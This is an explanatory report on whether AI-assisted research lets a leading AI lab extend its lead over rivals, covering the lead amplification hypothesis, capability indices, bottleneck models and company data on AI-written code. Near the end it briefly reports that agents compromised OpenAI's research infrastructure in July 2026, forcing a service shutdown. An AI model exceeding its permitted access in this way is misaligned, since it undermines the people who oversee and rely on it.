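# Has AI-Assisted Research Widened the Gaps Between Frontier AI Labs? The Evidence from 2024 to 2026

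## The claim that automated research enlarges a small lead

A frontier lab is a company whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability measured at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2020, according to Fortune, makes the Claude models. Google builds its Gemini models at Google DeepMind, its research arm. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, also counts Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as frontier companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with all of them, often with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

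Frontier labs now use their own AI models to help build the next ones. According to the lead amplification hypothesis, the lab with the slightly better model gets slightly better help, improves faster than its rivals and extends its lead. Some people expect this to decide the race between the labs.

### From one model to the next

Between one model and the next, a lab mostly runs experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. The engineers write the code for each experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments that models learn from.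 Ideas that work on a small scale go into a large training run. The model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers (post-training).

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI system that takes a description of what someone wants, then writes code, runs it and fixes the errors over many steps with little human input. This work is a good part of an engineer's job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists other work that labs can delegate to agents, such as filtering pretraining data and supplying the reward signal in post-training. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

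The scientist's job is harder to automate because it includes setting the direction of research and deciding whether a project goes ahead. Even a lab with unlimited programmers would have limited chips and would have to wait for its experiments to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

Labour uplift is how many times more work a researcher or engineer gets done with AI help. It differs from the research speed-up, which is the rate of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the rate without it. An engineer might write five times as much code while the lab's models improve only a little faster.

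### How a small lead would grow

Lead amplification has four steps:

1. One lab has a slightly better model than its rivals and puts it to work on its own research.
2. That lab's research then goes faster than its rivals' research.
3. Its next model arrives sooner, or improves by more.
4. The new model is a better research assistant still, and the lead grows again.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the strongest version of this view, which holds that once AI has taken over AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, and at an accelerating pace. Even if the first actor to reach that point had only a small lead, the others could not catch up.

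People easily confuse two claims about automated research. One is that AI speeds up AI research, and that better AI speeds it up more. The other is that the leader benefits more from this than its rivals. If every lab has about equally good AI assistants, research can accelerate enormously without any lab increasing its lead.

Whether AI progress will accelerate greatly is itself disputed. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. They put the chance at 18%, even assuming that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

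### Where the idea comes from

The feedback argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good was comparing machines with people and did not address two laboratories with similar machines.

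The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating a version of this claim in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts that Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", where fast meant weeks or hours and local meant that one AI would outstrip everything around it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies this idea to a race in which the nearest competitor might be only seven days behind. If the leading AI improves itself steeply enough in those seven days, its lead becomes a technological gulf, and the leader can shut its competitors down.

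Ten years later, a version of the idea appeared in Anthropic's pitch to investors. In April 2023, TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023) described a fundraising deck in which Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion over two years and planned a model far larger than any then in existence. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". VentureBeat connected the story with fears of "industrial capture", or control of the field by a handful of corporations.

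The deck may predict that automated research enlarges a lead, as it is often read, but its wording is less specific. Anthropic tied the prediction to models that could automate large parts of the economy, without singling out AI research. "Anyone" might include OpenAI, or it might mean only newcomers, in which case the prediction is that a leading group pulls ahead together. A company asking for billions also has good reason to say that the race will close soon. Still, the prediction can be checked, because the date it gave has arrived.

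The most detailed version of the claim is a work of fiction, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start out three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds its AI primarily to help with AI research. By early 2026 in the story, its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI assistants, and faster than its competitors' algorithms. This means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The figure excludes gains from more computing power, which *AI 2027* puts at about half of all AI progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, 50% faster algorithmic progress therefore raises the overall pace by about 25%.

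Later in the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding AI, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders each working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. If that is roughly right, a lab with much better coding agents than its rivals might gain little ground on them.

In *AI 2027*, even OpenBrain's lead is not secure. Competitors release models that match its older one, and in February 2027 China steals its best model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The scenario also assumes a single front-runner from the start, partly to avoid singling out a real company. If three labs were a few weeks apart, it would be much less clear whose lead automated research would enlarge, since one failed training run could set a lab back by more time than a better assistant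 saves.

### The case that labs speed up together

Yudkowsky himself raised the best puzzle for the hypothesis: if knowledge compounds, why hasn't the country with the most knowledge left every other country far behind? He answered that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. By contrast, none of early humans' genetic improvements passed into the chimpanzee gene pool, and humans did pull away. So whether a small lead grows depends a good deal on how much knowledge leaks from the leader to the followers.

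A lab's advances reach its rivals in several ways. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. Labs sell access to their models, so outsiders can work with the same tools. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Feedback loops are also common in technology without producing a runaway winner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Chip companies largely buy that software from outside suppliers, so the loop speeds up the industry more than it speeds up any one firm.

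In Yudkowsky's "global" scenario, many AI projects are similar enough to trade improvements, and they earn more by selling innovations than by keeping them secret. Those behind can catch up by buying knowledge cheaply, so leads stay small. He thought this less likely than the "local" scenario, in which one project pulls far ahead, mainly because he expected very large returns from AI that improves itself. He acknowledged, though, that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing their advances.

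The frontier labs of 2026 partly fit each picture. As in the local scenario, there are only a few of them, and they keep much of their research secret. But Yudkowsky imagined AI projects so different from one another that they could hardly exchange improvements. Today's leading models are large neural networks trained in broadly similar ways, so a technique that works in one lab will often work in another.

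A lab could try to stop the leaks by keeping its best model to itself. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to do this with models capable of AI research, and only a fifth expected public release. The most common reason, mentioned in 12 of the 25 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, which labs must divide between their own research and serving customers. But labs also have a financial reason to release their models. A startup founder in the study pointed out that labs have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see revenue growing.

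*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more directly against the idea of a durable lead, claiming that advantages in AI erode much faster than talk of an arms race suggests. Its main example is the narrowing American lead over China. But its comparisons stop in early 2025, before coding agents did much of the labs' work, so someone who believes in lead amplification can reply that the feedback had hardly begun.

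### What hangs on the answer

If the hypothesis is right, an advantage of a few months could decide who controls the most capable AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the fear that the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough for military and economic dominance over everyone else. The winning company might also have fewer people in a position to object. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that if a lab needs fewer human researchers, fewer people could end up controlling AI development. Concentration of power was among the worries that Field and colleagues heard most often.

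If the labs speed up together, several companies hold comparable systems, and customers and governments can switch between them. This outcome isn't necessarily good, and Yudkowsky expected such a world to have plenty of trade but no global coordination. In an intermediate case, a leading group leaves everyone else behind, and three or four companies hold power.

The belief that automated research enlarges a lead affects labs' behavior whether or not it is true. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, AI companies expect that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A lab that expects this will be afraid to automate slowly while its rivals do not. In 2026, staff of several leading labs signed a statement, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated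 AI development.

### Two ways to measure a lead

Measuring whether a lead has grown requires a scale that works across labs and years. A single benchmark, or standard test for AI models, becomes less useful for comparing them as scores approach 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks (its documentation lists 41) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of AI models that took the same tests, and gives more credit for doing well on harder ones.

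Epoch set the index's scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on it. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, a measure described below. A lead can be measured as a point gap, which is the difference between two labs' best scores on one date, or as a time lag, which is how long ago the leader first passed the follower's current score.

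Developers can inflate their scores by tuning models for particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, so the index may understate how far those models trail. Google DeepMind, one of the labs the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some DeepMind researchers worked on it. Epoch runs the index independently.

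The time horizon is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 50% of the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators time paid professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They run the AI on the same tasks, fit a curve of its success rate against human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person, so the figure does not mean it works alone for two hours.

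In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that people overstate its precision. Comparing labs is also harder because METR does not test every model, and in May 2026 it had no figure for either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR also warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable models.

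## What models of automated research predict for gaps

When every lab improves at the same steady pace, point gaps and time lags give the same information. When research speeds up, the two no longer change together, and how they differ depends on which labs speed up and why. Lead amplification therefore makes different predictions from the competing explanations, and simple arithmetic is enough to work them out.

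In a hypothetical example, the leading lab gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, that has been the frontier's actual pace since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. If a hypothetical follower is 4 months behind the leader, it trails by a third of a year's progress, or 4.7 points. Research then doubles in speed, to 28 points a year.

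### Four ways to double the speed

In the purest version of the feedback argument, a lab's speed depends only on how good its own AI is. This can be written as dC/dt = f(C), where C is the lab's capability, dC/dt is how fast that capability is rising, and f is any rule that turns capability into speed. Suppose research doubles in speed, from 14 to 28 points a year, once a lab's model reaches a certain score. The leader reaches that score four months before the follower, and during those months the gap grows from 4.7 points to 9.3. The gap then stops growing because both labs are improving at 28 points a year.

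The follower retraces the leader's path 4 months late under any rule f, however explosive, because nothing in the equation depends on the date or on the other lab. This counts against lead amplification. Better models may speed up research and so lead to still better models, but this loop alone cannot put a follower further behind in time. It can still make a fixed lag dangerous, as in Yudkowsky's example of a competitor seven days behind.

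Alternatively, all labs may speed up on the same date, perhaps because they all buy the same coding agents or learn of the same training method. Speed then depends only on time: dC/dt = v(t). If both labs go from 14 points a year to 28, the gap stays at 4.7 points, but the follower's time lag halves to 2 months because it covers those points twice as fast.

The time lag grows only if being ahead gives the leader something that the follower doesn't get when it reaches the same score, such as more money, more chips or better-kept secrets. In the extreme case, the leader doubles its speed and the follower doesn't speed up at all. After a year, the gap is 18.7 points and the lag is 8 months. If the follower instead gets half the boost and improves at 21 points a year, the gap after a year is 11.7 points and the lag is 5 months. In this second case, the lag first shrinks to 2.7 months, because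 the follower is moving through scores that the leader passed at the old, slower pace. The lag doesn't return to 4 months until eight months after the speed-up. A lag that shrinks just after a speed-up is therefore weak evidence against amplification.

Finally, the follower may copy the leader. Suppose both labs double their speed on the same date, and the follower gains another 2 points a year from the leader's former employees, published work and model outputs. After a year, the follower trails by 2.7 points, or a little over a month.

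| What speeds up research | Point gap after a year | Time lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting position) | 4.7 | 4 months |
| Each lab's own model, once it is good enough | 9.3 | 4 months |
| Something that reaches every lab on the same date | 4.7 | 2 months |
| An advantage that only the leader has | 18.7 | 8 months |
| Something that reaches every lab, plus copying by the follower | 2.7 | about 1 month |

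In all of these cases except the first, the best model in the world improves twice as fast as before, so the pace of the frontier alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

The leader may speed up because its own model has become good enough, or because it has an advantage that the follower will never get. In either case, the follower continues at its old pace for the next four months. Nobody can tell the two cases apart until the follower reaches the score at which the leader sped up.

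### Why time lags are the safer measure

Whether the gap between two labs grows can depend on the scale used to measure it. If the labs are 4.7 index points apart and both improve by a steady 14 points a year, the follower stays 4.7 points, or 4 months, behind. The gap between their time horizons still grows, because, as a rough rule, five points double the horizon. If the leader's best model starts with a horizon of 2 hours, the follower's starts at about 1 hour and 3 minutes. A year later both horizons are about seven times as long, roughly 14 hours for the leader and a little over 7 for the follower, so the gap has grown from 57 minutes to more than 6 hours.

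Neither scale is obviously the right one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the measurement of AI, describes the two charts as essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. Taking hours literally leads to the strange conclusion that the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, because it raised the time horizon from 293 minutes to 719.

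The index has a subtler problem. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation behind it, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α set to 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%. The step from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and the step from 50% to 88% as two only because of the shape of the curve. According to the essay, other S-shaped curves can fit the data as well and would give different distances between models, though the choice of curve affects small differences in the index far more than the overall trend. The gaps between frontier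 labs are small differences, so they are sensitive to that choice.

Time lags avoid this problem. Stretching or squeezing the scale changes how far apart two scores are but not which is higher, so the date when the leader first passed the follower's current score stays the same.

When an index combines several benchmarks, the choice of benchmarks can change both the order of the models and the gaps between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An index with more coding in it would therefore reduce Anthropic's lag or increase its lead.

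Lags also depend on release dates. Between releases, a follower's best score is fixed, so its lag grows by a day every day and then drops when its next model comes out. With a new model every four months, a lab can move from 2 months behind to 6 and back without any change in how fast it does research. Comparisons of a lab's lag over time are therefore fair only if each lag is measured on a day the lab releases a model.

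### How much a better assistant is worth

So far the doubling of speed has been an assumption. Bottlenecks determine whether automation can produce that doubling, and how much of it depends on having a slightly better model.

Toner and colleagues describe four ways automated research might develop. In the first, progress is explosive. AI takes over an ever larger share of the work, and its boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In the second, AI's share grows just as much, but each round of effort yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off. In the third, AI automates some tasks, but the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so humans remain central even though progress may be rapid.

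An intelligence explosion would produce enormous point gaps, but not necessarily longer lags. If capabilities level off, the follower reaches the same plateau a few months later and the point gap closes. If people remain central to research, a lead depends as much on having the best researchers as on having the best model.

When some research tasks remain unautomated, a better AI assistant may speed up a project only a little, because those tasks still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project, and a lab's AI codes 10 times as fast as a person. The project now takes 64% of the old time, 60% for everything else and 4% for coding, so it runs 1.56 times as fast. A rival lab whose AI codes 20 times as fast as a person needs 62% of the old time, so its project runs 1.61 times as fast. The rival's AI codes twice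 as fast as the first lab's, but its research is only 3% faster. Even with an AI that wrote code instantly, the project would run only 1.67 times as fast as it did without AI.

Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck that researchers argue about most. Economists treat research as a product of two inputs, chips (K) and thinking (L), and combine them with a formula known as a constant elasticity of substitution function:

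research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how well thinking and chips can replace each other. If ρ is positive, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is negative, the two are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits research effort no matter how much thinking a lab adds. With the equal weights used here, that limit is twice the original research effort if ρ is −1, but 32 times if ρ is −0.2. According to *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, most people in this debate agree that ρ is negative but disagree about how far below zero it is.

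Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's pessimistic argument that if chips and thinking are complements, an acceleration driven by software alone can last only until chips run short. Epoch acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, and it reasoned partly from other industries, where inputs are often complements to some degree.

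Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether researchers' thinking can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that it can when compute means a lab's total research compute, but not when compute is measured relative to the size of a frontier experiment. The difference makes sense because a lab that can learn what it needs from small experiments can run more of them as its software improves, so better thinking lets it learn more from the same chips. If the experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models, they need more compute as the models grow, and better thinking helps much less. It is still unclear which case is closer to the truth, and this is probably the most important open question in the theory.

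The discussion around *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI, includes an alternative in which more chips always help, but the gain from adding labour is capped at some multiple, however many chips there are. This would fit a world where experiment design cannot improve beyond a certain point.

Improvements also get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first. Economists measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and r is above 1, each improvement adds enough research effort to make the next one come faster, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that compute bottlenecks cut the effective r by about a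 factor of three, to below 1. This is because the estimate gives chips a weight of two thirds in research and labour one third, so doubling labour without adding chips raises research effort by only 26%.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden expect much more. They estimate about a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, better software alone will compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. If progress became three times as fast, a follower that stayed 4 months behind would trail by a year of progress at the old rate, or 14 points. But both estimates assume full automation, which is well beyond what the labs had done by 2026.

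A bottleneck reduces the advantage of having the better model and increases the advantage of having more of whatever is scarce. Toner and colleagues expect that if automation goes far, labs with the most chips will benefit most, since they can run more copies of their automated researchers or run them faster. If the lab with the best model also has the most chips, its lead could grow in both points and months. If a follower has more chips, automation could help it overtake the leader.

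Diminishing returns tend to favour followers, because the leader reaches the harder ideas first and slows down. If research speed halves above a certain score, the gap in the example falls from 4.7 points to 2.3, while the lag stays at 4 months. A shrinking point gap therefore doesn't prove that anyone is copying.

### Who gets to use the best model

A more basic doubt is whether self-improvement protects the current leader. Parker Whitfill, first author on the study of four labs, disputes the view that it offers today's model developers a way to win, and cites the argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it could secure America's lead over China. In Whitfill's example, OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would take the lead after spending far less, because it never had to develop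 GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The objection works because a lab's best model, unlike its best scientist, may be available to anyone who pays, including people at rival labs. The follower's research speed then depends on the best model it can rent, which may be better than the best model it can build.

People who replied to Whitfill suggested that the leading lab could keep its best agents for internal use and sell weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much outsiders can use them. OpenAI already hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought, the reasoning text they generate before answering, so that competitors can't train on it.

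A leader with a short lead can preserve it by withholding its best model for a short time. In the earlier example, the follower is 4 months behind, and research doubles in speed for any lab that has built or rented a good enough model. If the leader sells its best model at once, both labs speed up together, so the gap stays at 4.7 points and the lag falls to 2 months. If the leader waits 2 months, the follower speeds up 2 months late, and the gap settles at 7 points and the lag at 3 months. If the leader waits 4 months, the follower has built an equally good model by then and gains nothing from renting, so the lag stays at 4 months. Waiting longer doesn't increase it.

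A follower that rents GPT-8 also doesn't learn how OpenAI made it. To train a successor, it has to rediscover the methods or steal them, and it needs the chips. If it rediscovers them, it would do so with a better assistant than OpenAI had at the time, which supports Whitfill's view. If the follower obtains stolen copies of the model's weights, it no longer needs to rent the model.

Chips may be the leading lab's best protection. In Whitfill's account, once AI can fully replace a researcher, a lab's research labour is its human researchers plus the number of AI copies it can run. More efficient software lets a lab run more copies per chip, so a leader with better software and more chips would have more research labour than its rival, even if their models were equally intelligent. Until AI can fully replace researchers, human researchers still matter, and a rival can hire them away.

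The older debate about slow AI progress raised similar issues. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one project could come to dominate even without a sudden jump in capability. A few months later Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the writing of *AI 2027*, concluded that a key argument had an important flaw. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the flaw and recommends leaving the original post out of a collection of the year's best. Even people who take the idea seriously have found it harder than it looks to show that faster progress leads to a growing lead.

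### How large an effect the data could reveal

If lead amplification is real and each point of lead makes the leader's research 2% faster than its rival's, a lab with a 5-point lead improves 10% faster. On a base of 14 points a year, this adds 1.4 points to the gap in the first year, or about 1.6 if the speed advantage grows with the lead. If each point instead makes research 10% faster, the leader improves 50% faster and adds 7 points, or about 15 with compounding. Both percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real effect.

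Epoch AI gives the top models of 2026 a 90% interval of about three points on either side of their scores. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An extra 1.4 points would fall within that interval, and even with compounding, the smaller effect would take about 20 months to add 3 points. The larger effect should be visible within a year.

Even this is a little generous, because a change in a gap depends on four scores, one for each of two labs at each of two dates. If each score had an independent error of three points, the change would have an error of about six, which an effect of 7 points would barely exceed. The real error is probably smaller, because errors that affect two rival models equally cancel out of the gap between them. Some of the uncertainty in scores far above GPT-5's is of this kind, since the index measures every model relative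 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the whole upper end of the scale is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index, introduced in November 2026, which allows the kind of direct comparison between models needed here.

Time lags are no more precise. When scores rise 14 points a year, an error of three points in one score shifts the lag by about two and a half months, which is more than the difference between a lag that stays at 4 months and one that falls to 2.

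Detecting an acceleration in overall AI progress is easier, but still unreliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its method on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months if all models sped up. It took longer when only a quarter of them did, a case closer to one lab pulling ahead. When nothing had accelerated, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

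On real data, the same method found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, too early for coding agents to be a likely cause. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* offers another explanation, that benchmarks released from 2024 on separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could by itself produce a bend in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Experts don't fully agree on whether the whole frontier doubled its speed, so a 10% difference between two labs is unlikely to be detectable.

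Even the speed-ups in *AI 2027*, an aggressive forecast, suggest that the real effect could be smaller still. If a close rival's slightly weaker assistants raise its overall pace by 20%, against OpenBrain's 25% in early 2026, OpenBrain improves about 4% faster than the rival. That adds 0.6 points to its lead in a year, so gaining 3 points would take five years.

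## Company figures on AI-written code

The feedback loop can start only once AI does a substantial share of a lab's work. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories.

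Coding agents contributed little to these early figures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers first used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their text editors. AI could produce a quarter of the code this way without saving much time, because engineers still had to decide what to do next, fit the pieces together and test them.

Before Anthropic launched Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged, or added to its shared codebase. Google's figure was about ten times as high, probably because the two companies were counting different things rather than because Google was that much further along. Google counted AI code that engineers accepted. Anthropic counts merged lines that its records attribute to Claude, and admits the records have gaps.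 If an engineer pasted in a chatbot's answer, the records may well have listed the engineer as the author.

### The forecast of 90%

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), ChatGPT was still the default at OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and the average employee was spending less than 10% of their tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on Codex, the company's coding agent.

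Anthropic came closer to 90%, with Claude writing more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is slightly conservative because other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. Amodei was roughly right about Anthropic's direction, but eight months after the deadline the company still hadn't reported 90% for merged code.

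### When agents took over at Anthropic and OpenAI

The share of code that AI writes can't rise above 100%, so it stops being informative once it is high, but the amount of code per person can keep rising. At Anthropic, the amount per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

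Anthropic published this figure on June 4, 2026, while it was preparing to go public, as Fortune reported. That gave the company a reason to show off its productivity, although it wrote that eightfold "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. It also gave the baseline inconsistently, as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. 2024 is more plausible, because output had already risen a good deal by the end of 2025.

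Anthropic attributes the eightfold increase to "the typical engineer", but the number is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. A minority of very heavy users could account for much of the increase.

Kwa (2026), an analysis by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Most of the increase came in about half a year.

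By December 2025, the average OpenAI engineer had moved most of their use of the company's products to Codex. By June 2026, Codex produced 99% of the average engineer's output tokens, and ChatGPT produced the rest. This is a share of tokens, not code, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots, so the percentage exaggerates how much of the work had moved. In the research department, median AI use, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, which means it doubled about every five weeks.

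### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. These figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who build research infrastructure.

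OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. An hour of agent time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's work, and some researchers run four or more agents at once.

*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, Epoch AI, October 5, 2026) estimates the recent pace by fitting trend lines that can change slope partway through the data. If use kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so this pace can't last long.

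Growth was also uneven. Willison (2026), a post by the software developer Simon Willison, describes OpenAI's chart of the median researcher's daily use, which rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June, levelled off into July, then roughly quadrupled by late August. Willison's best guess is that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI was using a better model for its own research before anyone else could use it, which is the first step of lead amplification.

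Agent use quadrupled during weeks when OpenAI had cut back a central part of its research, so the increase may not mean that the research went faster. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks for reward, fell sharply. Some of the extra agent use may have gone into repairing the damage.

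### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, the most striking of the company figures, is easy to misread. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes up half of a researcher's time, even instantaneous coding only doubles the number of projects the researcher finishes. Code output also only doubles if each project uses the same amount of code as before. Kwa points out that if the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, code output could never have risen eightfold, however fast the agents were. Anthropic's staff must therefore be using more code per project. Either the extra code replaces some of the researchers' thinking, for instance when they test five ideas instead of picking the best one, or much of it has little value.

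Kwa mostly takes the first view. The simplest version of the estimate uses a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

labour uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increases, and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, labour uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83, even though AI helps only with coding.

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. Kwa therefore also tried the constant elasticity of substitution function with different values of σ, the elasticity. The two kinds of work are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. For each value, Kwa calculated how much AI must speed up an hour of coding to produce eight times the code.

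| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers move their time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up could produce eight times the code. Their gain comes from having much more time for other work. If the two are close substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up produces the same increase in code. Kwa rules out the top row as implausible because it would mean Anthropic's researchers spend under 4% of their time on code.

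The stability is partly luck, because the effect of σ happens to cancel out when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), and 8 is close to that. The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at one half because that was roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

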